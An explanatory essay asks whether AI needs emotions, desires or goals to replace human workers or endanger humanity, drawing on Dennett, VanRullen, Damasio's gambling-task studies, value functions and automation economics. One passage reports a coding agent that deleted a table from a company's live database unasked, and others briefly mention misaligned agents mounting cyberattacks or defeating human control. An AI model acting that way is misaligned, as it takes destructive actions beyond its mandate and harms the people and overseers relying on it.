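# Does AI need emotions or desires to threaten human work and survival?

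## What does it mean to say that a machine has emotions, desires or goals?

Feeling, wanting and ability can occur separately in a machine, although they mostly occur together in humans. Someone who wants a promotion, for example, usually feels something about it and has some skill at pursuing it. Philosophers, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and the general public disagree about whether AI would need emotions or desires to put people out of work or endanger humanity. A common view is that a machine feels nothing and wants nothing, and so poses neither threat. The usual reply is that only ability matters. Both sides often talk as though feeling, wanting and ability also occurred together in machines.

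The everyday claim that AI cannot do much harm because it has no emotions or desires combines three separate claims. The first is about inner experience, and the second is about what drives behaviour. The third is that a thing without feelings or wants cannot do much harm. This last claim needs its own defence, since floods have neither feelings nor wants and still drown people.

### Four properties

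The strongest claim in this area is that a machine has *felt emotion*, meaning emotion it experiences, so that there is something it is like to have it. Nobody knows how to test for this. *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (VanRullen, 2025) reviews the main scientific theories of consciousness and finds that they conflict. Some rule out experience in a neural network running on ordinary chips, while others tie it to the right kind of computation, which a machine could in principle carry out. VanRullen thinks today's language models have no experience, because they learn words mainly from other words and lack the links to perception and action that give words their meaning for us, but he calls the assumptions behind this view reasonable but unproven.

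A *functional emotion* is an internal state that shapes behaviour much as an emotion would, whether or not the animal or machine feels anything. Fear narrows an animal's attention, makes it flee and later keeps it away from the place where it was frightened. A machine state with similar effects would count as functional fear. Researchers can look for such states, and they have found emotion-like patterns inside language models.

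A system is *goal-directed* if it selects actions because they lead to some outcome, and changes them when circumstances change. The second condition matters most, since many devices bring about an outcome as long as nothing gets in the way. *Capability*, the weakest of the four, is what a system can do, measured by its success at tasks, regardless of its internal workings. VanRullen uses Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's well-known definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The goals in that definition can belong to whoever sets the test rather than to the system.

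The word "desire" can mean a felt want or, in a weaker sense, any stable goal that explains what a system does. Someone who says a machine doesn't "want" anything may be denying either one, and the two denials require quite different evidence.

The claims are listed from the one that commits a speaker to the most to the one that commits a speaker to the least, but a creature need not satisfy the weaker claims before the stronger ones. A mouse, for example, very probably feels things but cannot do algebra. For this reason, VanRullen treats experience and intelligence as two separate axes, and suspects that people expect conscious machines soon mainly because they see capability rising and assume that experience will rise with it.

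A thermostat can perform only one task, closing a switch when the room cools. It hardly counts as goal-directed, because it goes on closing the same switch even if someone disconnects the boiler. Nothing in it functions as an emotion, and almost nobody thinks it feels the cold.

A chess engine can beat any human at chess, and within the game it is plainly goal-directed. It will give up its queen if that leads to mate, and it changes its plan with each reply. It has no goals outside the game. Some engines search for longer when their evaluation of the position drops, which could loosely be called a slight functional form of worry, but there is little else to suggest that they have emotions.

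An AI *agent* is a system that plans and takes actions over many steps, usually with tools. Suppose a user asks one to book a trip to Lisbon by Tuesday for under 300 euros. The direct flight has sold out, so the agent looks at other airports, then at a train to one of them, and opens an account with an airline in order to pay. The trip is its *final goal*, which it pursues for its own sake, though the goal came from the user. The airline account is an *instrumental goal*, which it pursues only as a means to the trip. Its capability is broad, since the same system could also draft a contract. Experiments are needed to determine whether it has functional emotions. It can book the trip whether or not it feels anything, which is in dispute.

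### The intentional stance

It is natural to say that the travel agent "wants" to get its user to Lisbon. *Intentional Systems*, by the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), gives the classic account of why such talk is useful. Dennett's example is a person playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. The player could take the *physical stance* and trace the electricity through the circuits, which would work in principle but take far too long. The player could also take the *design stance* and work out from the program what the machine should do, but by 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their own programmers to do this. The player can still take the *intentional stance*, which means assuming that the machine has certain information and goals, working out the most rational move, and expecting the machine to make it. A repairman can take the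 physical stance toward the same computer without contradicting the player.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, described how to predict an object's behavior by treating it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what it ought to desire. We then predict that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. The method works on people nearly all the time, on most mammals, and on chess computers. For example, we can predict that a chess computer won't take a knight if doing so would lose it a rook.

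An obvious objection is that this is only a manner of speaking, and in the earlier paper Dennett half agrees. His definition requires only that ascribing beliefs and desires to such systems yields good predictions, not that the systems really have them. The predictions are the same if one talks instead of stored information and goal specifications. It also makes no difference whether the machine is conscious. A sceptic can still "refuse to adopt the Intentional stance toward the computer, and accept its checkmates".

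By 1981 Dennett was making a stronger claim, that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably predictable when treated as having them. One objection is that everything would then qualify, even a lectern, which could be said to believe it stands at the centre of the civilised world and to want to stay there. Dennett replies that the lectern does not qualify, because attributing beliefs and desires to it adds no predictive power when we already know it will stay put. A harder objection is that talk of wants merely reflects our ignorance, since an engineer who understood every circuit could do without it. Dennett answers by imagining Martians who can predict every particle on Wall Street. They could foresee each finger movement of a broker ordering 500 shares of General Motors, but they would miss a real pattern unless they also saw that countless other movements would have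 placed the same order.

Some philosophers dispute this. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Searle held that words derive their meaning from minds, whereas the mind's own states are intrinsically about things. By the same reasoning, a chess engine "wants" to win only because we interpret it that way. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, accepts more of the theory but adds the condition that attributing a goal must tell us something a purely mechanical description would miss. An animal seeks food in many ways, prompted by many different sights and smells, and only the goal of getting food shows what unites them. A thermostat has a single mechanism, so saying "it wants the room warmer" adds nothing to the wiring diagram.

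Dennett reaches a similar conclusion by imagining a more capable thermostat. It can see when occupants are shivering and has enough geographical information to conclude that Winnipeg is cold in December. It can also buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. The original device could just as well have regulated the speed of a train, but the enriched one is hard to use for anything except keeping a room warm, so it no longer seems absurd to call that its goal. The travel agent does far better on either test than the original thermostat.

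The weak sense of "want" seems to be the useful one for predicting harm, because it concerns what a system will do. But a successful prediction doesn't show whether the system feels anything, and a goal that explains its behaviour on one task may not explain its behaviour on another.

### How a language model learns, and how it becomes an agent

*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, an essay posted on an online forum, argues that this stance is the best tool available for explaining large language models, and the way developers make them helps to explain why. A language model is a huge set of adjustable numbers that turns a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. Developers feed it passages, compare its prediction with the word that really came next, and adjust the numbers slightly to make that word more probable. They repeat this across a large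 part of all the text they can obtain. The model picks up whatever helps prediction, and nobody writes in the rules of grammar or chemistry. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and human raters, another model or an automatic check, such as whether the code runs, scores them. The procedure uses this score, called the *reward*, to adjust the model's numbers so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward is itself just a number, and nothing in the procedure requires the model to enjoy it. Training strengthens whatever scored well, which may differ from what the developers had in mind. A difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend is called *misalignment*.

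Developers turn the model into an agent by running it in a loop. An ordinary program gives it a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a payment form. The model writes a request to use a tool, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there until the task is done. Developers can also apply reinforcement learning to whole tasks, rewarding the runs that succeed. This favours models that find another way when their first attempt fails, which is the behaviour described in the definition of goal-directedness. The travel agent is still a text predictor, connected to a program that acts on what it writes.

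### Disputes about words and disputes about facts

Experts argue about whether an AI system has goals "of its own". Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recorded this disagreement in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts on 24 risks, including one titled "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". The survey used the Delphi method. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts gave anonymous ratings and reasons, which they could revise after reading what the others wrote.

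Some panellists objected to the title because, they wrote, AI has no true goals or sentience. One attributed the harm to "human values imprinted into the model". Another panellist replied that this view defines "agency" too rigidly in human terms, and cited a story then circulating on social media about a coding agent that had deleted a table from a company's live database. The panellist argued that the agent was surely working through some sub-task on a checklist it had made for itself, and that this deserves to count as pursuing a goal even if the goal did not arise the way a person's does. The same mistake could do more harm in a national database of airline passengers.

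These experts could agree that the agent deleted the table, that nobody had asked it to, and that it perhaps felt nothing, yet still disagree about whether it had a "goal". Defining the word settles the disagreement. The agent had a goal in the weak sense but not in the strong one, and the data are gone whichever definition we use.

Other comments on the same risk disagree about the world, so no definition will settle them. One panellist extrapolated that by 2030 AI models would reliably and independently complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, enough for a misaligned agent to sustain a sophisticated cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Another expected a growing number of narrow systems and many smaller accidents, whereas others feared a single superintelligence. On average, the panel put the chance of catastrophic harm from this risk by 2030 at about 17 per cent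 if organisations and governments carry on as now, and at 9 per cent if they take pragmatic precautions. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts' views on severity differed most over how likely the catastrophic outcomes were, and that misalignment is among the risks with no historical record on which to base an estimate. They class the panel's disputes over who should be responsible for addressing each risk as largely normative, so more data would not end them.

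Agreeing on definitions will probably not settle the wider argument about AI. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI and find the premises on which optimists and pessimists diverge. On existential risk, 40 per cent of the root disagreements concerned causes, 26 per cent forecasts, 19 per cent present facts and 11 per cent values, which leaves about 4 per cent for definitions. On jobs, 48 per cent concerned forecasts and 38 per cent causes, and definitions hardly figured. Definitions and values seemed to matter more than one would expect only on AI companionship, where the sample was too small to be sure. The guests of one podcast are not representative of people in general, and the models had to infer the two-fifths of definitions that speakers left unstated. In this material, the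 claim that AI is harmless because it lacks evolved drives appears as a claim about causes, and it needs to be answered as one.

### Necessary or sufficient, and for which outcome?

A condition is *necessary* for an outcome if the outcome cannot happen without it, and *sufficient* if it guarantees the outcome. Oxygen is necessary for a fire but not sufficient, since air does not catch fire by itself. In the everyday claim, feeling or wanting is necessary for danger, so one clear case of danger without either would refute it. "Capability is enough" is a claim of sufficiency. Taken strictly, it is false, because a capable machine that nobody switches on does nothing. Its defenders mean that capability is enough under present conditions, where employers want lower costs and users have many different motives.

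VanRullen quotes a thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that tests whether a machine must be conscious to be dangerous. Suppose you analyse a program and find that running it will destroy the human race. If someone then tells you that the program will also be conscious, your prediction stays the same. This shows that consciousness adds nothing to the danger once the behaviour is fixed, but not that a program could behave so dangerously without it. VanRullen allows that consciousness would be necessary if some advanced abilities turned out to depend on it, because a program would then need it to be capable enough to be dangerous.

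The possible outcomes also need definitions. *Displacement* is the loss of paid tasks, jobs or hiring because machines do the work. It includes graduates who are never hired as well as clerks who are dismissed. *Extinction* is the death of all humans. *Disempowerment* is the loss of human influence over institutions and the future, even if people survive. An *existential catastrophe* is either extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future, so disempowerment qualifies only if it is permanent.

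The definition of a threat can prejudge whether AI needs goals to pose one. VanRullen defines existential risk as the threat from a system with both the capability and the objective, direct or indirect, to eradicate humanity. This definition requires the system to have a goal, and he excludes misuse because the danger then comes mostly from the user. By contrast, the Delphi panel's "loss of human agency" can happen simply because people hand key decisions to AI systems. Defining each outcome by what happens to people, whatever the cause, leaves open whether AI needs goals to bring it about.

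"Catastrophic" is even more ambiguous. The Delphi panel defined it as more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. By that standard, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments with a threshold closer to 800 million deaths produced figures between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030. Much of the gap comes from the different thresholds, but some may come from who was answering, since specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do. None of the panel's percentages is an estimate of extinction.

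For each of the twelve combinations of four properties and three outcomes, we ask whether the property is necessary for the outcome and whether it is sufficient.

| | Displacement | Extinction | Disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt emotion | ? | ? | ? |
| Functional emotion | ? | ? | ? |
| Goal-directedness | ? | ? | ? |
| Capability | ? | ? | ? |

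## Can a machine be highly capable without emotion?

Even if emotion never caused harm directly, AI might need it to displace workers or cause an existential catastrophe. A machine has to be very capable to replace an accountant, and more capable still to defeat human efforts to control it. If no machine could become capable enough to do either without emotion, a machine without emotion would pose neither threat. Several psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers have suggested that intelligence depends on emotion. Most of them mean functional emotion, whereas people who say that machines feel nothing usually mean felt emotion.

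### Emotion as an interrupt

In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, gave an early account of what emotion might do for a thinking system. He started from the fact that people have many needs but can attend to only a few things at once. Often they can queue their goals. Someone who gets hungry while writing a letter can finish the letter and then eat. Simon thought a system could handle many goals this way without any special mechanism for emotion.

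Queuing goals fails when something cannot wait, such as a fire in the next room. A mind in a dangerous world therefore needs an interrupt system that monitors almost continuously for signs of trouble, such as a loud noise, severe thirst or an alarming memory. When the system detects one, it sets the current task aside and substitutes new goals. Simon identified emotion with this mechanism, which would explain why emotion fades with practice. A novice cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, but rarely needs to once balancing has become part of the task.

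Simon wrote that he was discussing human behaviour, not the capabilities of computers. He also largely set feelings aside, assuming that they come from the bodily arousal that an interruption triggers. His theory therefore gives us a reason to expect functional emotion, but not felt emotion, in any system with many needs, limited attention and an unpredictable environment. The mechanism can be very simple. Simon pointed out that EPAM, an early program that simulated rote learning, could already interrupt its learning to attend to a new syllable. Few people would say that a laptop feels fear when it pauses a film to warn about its battery, though it does much the same thing.

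Sloman and Croucher (1981), in *Why robots will have emotions*, described emotions as arising from interactions among motives, beliefs and perceptions, as when a threat to one motive disturbs the pursuit of another. Many readers concluded that robots need emotions to be intelligent. Sloman (2004), in *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, replied that he and Croucher had never claimed this. A robot with limited resources in a fast-changing environment needs quick, crude alarm mechanisms, and these make emotional states possible as a side effect, much as a car engine makes noise that doesn't help turn the wheels.

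Sloman also complained that the word "emotion" is too vague to support the claim that intelligence requires it. If the word covers every goal and preference, then intelligent action does require emotion, because a system with no preferences has no basis for choosing one option over another. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen similarly argues that intelligence cannot be separated from values. But if "emotion" means a state in which one part of the mind disrupts another, intelligence doesn't require it, and such states often interfere with sensible decisions.

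Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, was more inclined to think that emotion is necessary. In *Emotion*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, he wrote that the real question is "whether machines can be intelligent without any emotions". Any goal that lasts long enough will conflict with others, so a long project needs some defence against competing interests. Minsky imagined a part of the mind called Work, which tries to continue while another part, Sleep, tries to stop. Work cannot trigger Anger directly, so it creates a fantasy about a Professor Challenger, and the resulting anger keeps the thinker awake. Minsky suspected that machines able to alter their own abilities would also need complex checks and balances. That seems plausible, but the checks need not resemble anger, because an AI agent does not get sleepy and the program that runs it can set its priorities from outside.

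### What happens when people lose their gut feelings

The best-known evidence that good decisions need emotion comes from people with brain damage. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed the *somatic marker hypothesis* to explain their difficulty making decisions. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of research on what people know without being aware of it, describes the hypothesis as the scientific version of "gut feeling". According to the hypothesis, we learn to associate situations with the bodily changes that accompanied them, and a similar situation later revives the association and influences our choice. For example, if a business partner once cheated you, a similar offer may make you uneasy before you have worked out what is wrong with it. Damasio thinks the brain learns these associations in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, behind the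 forehead. The body doesn't have to react again each time, because the brain can often bypass it.

*Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) introduced a card game, now known as the Iowa gambling task, to measure the problem. Each player starts with a $2,000 loan of play money and picks cards one at a time from four decks, trying to make as much profit as possible. The game stops after 100 cards, but the players don't know this in advance. Every card pays something, and some also carry an unpredictable penalty.

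| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties | Total penalties per ten cards | Net result per ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Frequent, smaller | $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | Rare, larger | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Frequent, smaller | $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | Rare, larger | $250 | +$250 |

At these rates, a player who drew only from A and B would lose 2,500 dollars, more than the loan, while a player who drew only from C and D would gain the same amount.

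The 44 healthy players tried all four decks, favoured A and B for a while and then moved mostly to C and D. The patients with ventromedial damage, a man known as E.V.R. and six others, kept going back to A and B. Brain damage in general does not explain the result, because nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain played much like the healthy group, although several had poor memories. E.V.R. had a perfect score on a standard test of finding and switching rules, and he solved social problems described in words about as well as healthy people. Yet he played just as badly when he repeated the game over the following months, while healthy players improved.

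The patients noticed their losses and, like healthy players, avoided a deck for a while after a heavy penalty, but they returned to it after a few more picks. Bechara and colleagues concluded that the patients chose according to immediate prospects, and considered two explanations. The patients might have been unable to keep future outcomes in mind long enough to reason about them, or they might have pictured those outcomes without marking them as good or bad, as the somatic marker hypothesis implies. Preliminary results favoured the second explanation, or a combination of the two.

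Later critics doubted that healthy players rely on gut feelings in this game. Bechara's group had asked players open-ended questions about what they knew and felt, and in 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland argued that such questions were too vague to reveal what players understood. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* recounts that they wrote a new questionnaire, which asked players to rate each deck, explain the rating and estimate the deck's average wins and losses. They held that players learn enough early in the game to choose well without relying on implicit emotion. Players can know that deck A loses money without knowing exactly how much, so this view is compatible with the 1994 experimenters' report that even people with superior memory and IQ could not work out the exact net result of each deck.

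*Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* lists further objections, including that it is unclear whether emotions come before or after the choices, and that healthy players differ a lot in their strategies. Defenders reply that other kinds of data also support the hypothesis, and that its critics wrongly assume the markers must be unconscious or must replace reasoning. Researchers also dispute whether bodily responses play an important role in producing emotion. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a review of the neuroscience, calls the evidence against such a role "rather overwhelming".

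Sloman's objection matters more for machines, since it would hold even if Damasio's data were beyond dispute. Damage to the frontal lobes impairs both emotion and decision-making, but this doesn't show that decision-making needs emotion, because both may depend on the same mechanism.

### Machines at the card table

Language models can play the gambling task too. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave an 80-round version to 120 people and to five models from 2024 and early 2025. They reworded the instructions and changed the payoffs so that the models could not just recall the published game. All five models chose the good decks more consistently than the people, and most came close to the best strategies known for such problems.

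The comparison was not entirely even, because the models received a written record of their earlier choices and results before each choice, while the people saw their results one round at a time. The models also did not behave like people with better judgement. In a second game, which displayed the odds, people bet more as their chances improved, but the models hardly adjusted their bets. Among people, failing to adjust bets this way is associated with addiction and depression. Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that a system needs a human-style gut feeling to give up quick gains for larger long-term ones.

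A smaller experiment suggests that something like a gut feeling can still help. In *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, Glover (2026) used a one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, which is tiny by current standards. Glover recorded the emotion-related pattern in the model's internal activity during an experience, then added part of it back when a similar situation arose. The model made good choices 52 per cent of the time with only a written description of past experiences, 80 per cent with both the description and the stored pattern, and 22 per cent with only the pattern.

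Glover compares the model that had only the description to Damasio's patients, who knew what was risky but did not act on it. The result is good evidence that a functional emotion can help a weak model use what it knows, but much weaker evidence that capable models need one, because the larger models Li and colleagues tested did well with only a written record.

### Emotion as a value function

Reinforcement learning offers a more precise description of the job that gut feelings may do. A *value function* estimates how much reward a system can expect from its present situation onwards, and the system can use that estimate to choose what to do now. The usual formula is:

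V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here *s* is the situation, r₁ is the reward from the next step, r₂ is the reward from the step after that, and so on. E means the average over the possible outcomes. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a machine must choose between two routes. The first gives a reward of 3 immediately and then ends. The second has three steps, with rewards of 0, 0 and 10. If γ is 0.9, the second route is worth 0 + (0.9 × 0) + (0.81 × 10) = 8.1 at the start. Its value rises to 9 after one step and to 10 after two. A machine with an accurate value function will choose the second route, whereas one that considers only the next reward will choose the first, much as the frontal patients chose the 100-dollar cards.

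The value function also speeds up learning. If the machine takes the first step of the longer route and lands in a situation worth only 2, when it expected one worth 9, the route's estimated value from the start falls from 8.1 to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The training procedure can use this drop to make the first step less likely in future, without waiting for the route to end.

The AI researcher and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever compared human emotion to "some kind of a value function thing" in machine learning in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). He recalled reading about a man who stopped feeling any emotion after brain damage. The man remained articulate and could solve small puzzles, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that evolution built emotions into the way people judge how well they are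 doing, and that emotions work in so many situations because they are fairly simple. They can also mislead us, as hunger arguably does where food is abundant.

Sutskever did not think the analogy was great, because value functions played little part in how developers were then training language models. He said the usual method was to let a model work through a whole problem, grade the final answer and apply that grade to every step. He expected value functions to make training more efficient but thought developers could achieve the same things without them, "just more slowly". Slow learning is a much bigger problem for an animal than for a developer, because a mouse may not survive its first mistake with a cat, whereas a company can repeat the same programming task as often as it can pay for.

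On this account, a capable system needs some way to tell good situations from bad ones before it is too late, and emotion is the way evolution gave us. A chess engine does this with a number that rates the position, and it beats every human player. *Emotion, Cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper in the journal *Minds and Machines*, considers the stronger claim that machine intelligence will fall short of ours because machines have no conscious experience of emotion. The paper accepts that emotion plays various roles in human thinking but finds the claim about conscious experience unpersuasive. Someone could still call a value function combined with an interrupt system a functional emotion. Advanced agents may well need functional emotion in that sense, but it is so broad that it covers machinery nobody had in mind when they said that computers have no emotions.

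### Intelligence and consciousness as separate dimensions

VanRullen reaches a similar conclusion about consciousness in general. He places intelligence and consciousness on separate axes and argues that existential risk rises with intelligence and, as a first approximation, does not depend on consciousness. He asks us to imagine a magic wand that makes an existing AI system conscious without changing its intelligence. The system would have experiences but no new abilities, so it is hard to see why it would suddenly endanger humanity.

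VanRullen allows for an exception, which is that some advanced abilities might depend on consciousness. He calls this "conscious supremacy", by analogy with quantum supremacy, the idea that quantum computers can do things ordinary ones can't. Candidate abilities include general reasoning, forming concepts, monitoring one's own thinking and understanding the world through perception and action. If one of them does require consciousness, enlarging today's systems will eventually stop making them more capable, and companies competing to build more capable AI will end up making it conscious, whether or not they mean to.

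Even this exception would not make felt emotion necessary. Although felt emotion requires consciousness, an AI may be able to be conscious without feeling emotion. VanRullen notes that a conscious AI might have experiences that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

Some researchers once expected progress to depend on giving machines something like emotion. MindBlog's *Do intelligent robots need emotion?* (2017) summarises neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa's view that designers of human-like robots should integrate emotion and cognition throughout. Two years later, Damasio and Kingson Man proposed machines that monitor their own internal condition and keep it within safe limits, as living things do. They called this the "artificial equivalent of feeling", according to SelfAwarePatterns' *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019). The developers of large language models instead trained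 them to predict text and then to score well on tasks.

AI has become much more capable by this route. In May 2026, VanRullen placed AI systems relatively low on both axes, partly because they coped poorly with anything far from their training. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for generations. Such abilities are hard to describe as low intelligence. But researchers have found emotion-like patterns inside language models, so these systems may have functional emotions, and their success doesn't prove that a machine can do without them. A better test would be to suppress the patterns and see which abilities disappear.

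The same systems also cast doubt on conscious supremacy. If VanRullen is right that they have no experience, then much general reasoning does not require consciousness, and conscious supremacy can hold only for abilities they still lack. If he is wrong, we cannot infer from their achievements whether consciousness was needed. But we also could not safely assume that machines feel nothing, which is the premise of the everyday argument that they are harmless.

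## Does replacing human workers require a machine that wants or feels anything?

A machine that can do an accountant's work doesn't replace any accountants until somebody decides to use it. The machine would need feelings or wants to replace them only if these affected that decision or the quality of its work. Economists have a standard model of the decision, which they developed with industrial robots and office software in mind.

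### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a long list of tasks. A job is a bundle of tasks that one person does. A payroll clerk, for example, collects timesheets, checks them, corrects mistakes and answers complaints. The employer gives each task to whichever of labour or machine does it more cheaply at the required quality. Suppose a worker costs *w* dollars an hour and completes *h* units of a task in that time, while a machine costs *r* dollars an hour and completes *m* units. In simplified form, the machine gets the task if:

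r / m < w / h

If a clerk costs $30 an hour and checks 20 timesheets in that time, each check costs $1.50. Software that costs $6 an hour and checks 600 reduces that to one cent. The employer will buy the software to check timesheets and, at least for now, keep the clerk to answer complaints.

The only facts about the machine that matter in this comparison are its price and its rate of work. The only motive in the model is the employer's wish to pay less for the same result. The worker's wants matter indirectly, because holding out for better pay raises *w* and makes the machine cheaper by comparison. By the same logic, a machine that wanted pay and time off would threaten the clerk less, because it would cost more and work fewer hours.

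Lamplighters lost their jobs to a machine with no goals. In *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2024), the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne recall that the first electric street lamps each had their own switch, which made the job so easy that children could do it on their way to school. Later, substations switched the lamps from a distance, and demand for lamplighters collapsed. The new system did not have to copy the lamplighters' physical movements. A lighting circuit is no more goal-directed than a thermostat, so displacement does not always require goals, even in the weak sense.

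Losing tasks to machines need not reduce the total amount of work for people. Automation lowers costs, which can raise sales and increase demand for the tasks that people still do. New technology also creates tasks for people, such as maintaining the machines, and in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model this "reinstatement effect" always raises the demand for labour. Using industry data, they attributed slower US employment growth over the previous three decades to faster automation (especially in manufacturing), slower creation of new tasks for people, and slower productivity growth.

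### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A company answers support tickets for online shops, and each ticket costs it $4 in workers' time. It then buys an AI system that costs $0.80 a ticket and passes 15 per cent of tickets to a worker. The company pays for the AI on every ticket and for the worker on 15 per cent of them, so the average cost is:

$0.80 + (0.15 × $4) = $1.40

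The AI would save the company money even if it passed on 79 per cent of tickets, so it doesn't need to be as good as the worker.

If the tickets it passes on take no longer than the others, the hours of human work per ticket fall to 15 per cent of what they were. Total hours then hold up only if the number of tickets rises by a factor of 1/0.15, or about 6.7. Whether that happens depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. If the elasticity ε is constant and the company passes the whole saving on to the shops, then:

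(4 / 1.40)^ε = 6.7, so ε = ln 6.7 / ln 2.86 ≈ 1.8

In other words, each 1 per cent cut in price would have to bring in roughly 1.8 per cent more tickets. That is a lot to ask, since the number of tickets depends largely on how many parcels go missing. The result also depends on how much of the saving reaches the customer and on how hard the remaining tickets are:

| Case | New price per ticket | Human hours per ticket | Rise in volume needed | Elasticity needed |
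|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company passes on the whole saving | $1.40 | 15% of before | 6.7 times | 1.8 |
| Company passes on half the saving | $2.70 | 15% of before | 6.7 times | 4.8 |
| Company passes on the whole saving, but the workers' tickets take twice as long | $2.00 | 30% of before | 3.3 times | 1.7 |

The example also assumes that the AI recognises the tickets it can't handle. If it wrongly closed one ticket in 19, and each mistake cost $50 in refunds and lost business, the saving would disappear.

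In *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*, Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues (2026) describe firms that reversed their automation of customer service because quality fell, with the payments company Klarna as the main example. They also report that in Indian call centres a human agent costs about 8 to 20 rupees a minute and a professionally managed voice AI about 4 to 9. By these figures, which come mostly from vendors' price guides, the human costs roughly twice as much, although they write that the difference is four to five times. They also cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that by 2030 an AI system will cost more than $3 for each problem it resolves, which is more than many offshore agents cost. If that happens, some companies may hire people again because they are cheaper.

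### The claim that human traits protect jobs

Someone who thinks feelings protect jobs can accept all of this arithmetic and still object that a machine without feelings cannot do certain tasks well enough, however little it costs.

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) is the best-known attempt to work out which tasks are safe from automation. Frey and Osborne, with a group of machine-learning researchers, judged whether computers could do all the tasks of 70 occupations, given enough data. They then trained a statistical model to predict those judgements from nine ratings in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, including finger dexterity, originality, negotiation, and caring for others. Applying the model to 702 occupations, they estimated that 47 per cent of American employment was in jobs with at least a 70 per cent chance of being automatable, perhaps within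 a decade or two.

Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent figure refers to existing jobs that machines could take over. They explicitly did not predict how employment would change. Their model reproduced the original 70 judgements well, but this shows only that the judgements were consistent with the ratings.

"The Future of Employment" (Frey and Osborne, 2013) identified three "engineering bottlenecks" that would protect jobs: handling irregular objects in cluttered places, creative intelligence and social intelligence. Computers struggled to recognise emotions in real time and lacked the common sense that conversation requires. Computers could easily produce novelty, but nobody could state what people value in a joke or a painting clearly enough to program it. Engineers could in principle solve all of these problems without building a machine that feels anything.

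By the time of their reappraisal, Frey and Osborne thought that engineers had partly done so. As a rule of thumb, they wrote, AI can potentially automate tasks that people can do remotely. Walmart was already using AI to negotiate prices with suppliers. Frey and Osborne expected telemarketers, travel agents and call-centre operators to disappear, but thought that people would keep work that depends on meeting in person and on long relationships. Amazon, for example, gave large brands such as Nestlé a human account manager and used AI to negotiate smaller contracts. They also doubted that larger models alone would extend automation much further, a forecast that today's AI agents have made out of date.

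Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compared Frey and Osborne's risk scores with American employment and wages from 2019 to 2024, and describe how robotics and language models have reduced the bottlenecks to automation. Slides from the Chicago Fed list writing, editing, programming, sales and customer service as highly susceptible to automation, based on how people use Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Frey and Osborne had rated many of these occupations as fairly safe.

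Isabella Loaiza and Roberto Rigobon of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) make a newer case for human traits, using the acronym EPOCH for five groups of capabilities: empathy, presence, opinion (which includes judgement and ethics), creativity and hope. According to MIT Sloan's *These human capabilities complement AI’s shortcomings*, they sorted O*NET's 19,000 or so tasks into 750 clusters of similar work. They scored each cluster on its risk of automation, how much AI could assist the worker, and how much it relied on EPOCH capabilities, then compared the scores with changes in American employment between 2016 and 2024.

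Work with a high risk of automation tended to lose jobs, and so did work in which AI could assist people. Loaiza and Rigobon explain the second result by higher productivity, which lets a firm produce more without hiring. All five EPOCH groups were associated with employment growth, hope most strongly and opinion next. Rigobon (2026), in a set of slides titled *The EPOCH of AI*, describes all these effects as positive and statistically significant but gives no figures.

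This evidence is weaker than it may seem. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so about six of the eight years came before companies could use anything like it. The result is also a correlation. Care work may have grown because the population is ageing, and management because large companies employ more managers, regardless of what machines can do. Most importantly, the EPOCH score is based on whether a task uses capabilities that Loaiza and Rigobon think AI lacks. Their list includes causal reasoning, critical thinking and originality alongside empathy, and AI's recent mathematical proofs make it hard to argue that it lacks all of these. Experiments are needed to find out whether a machine that may feel nothing can do the work that people use empathy to do.

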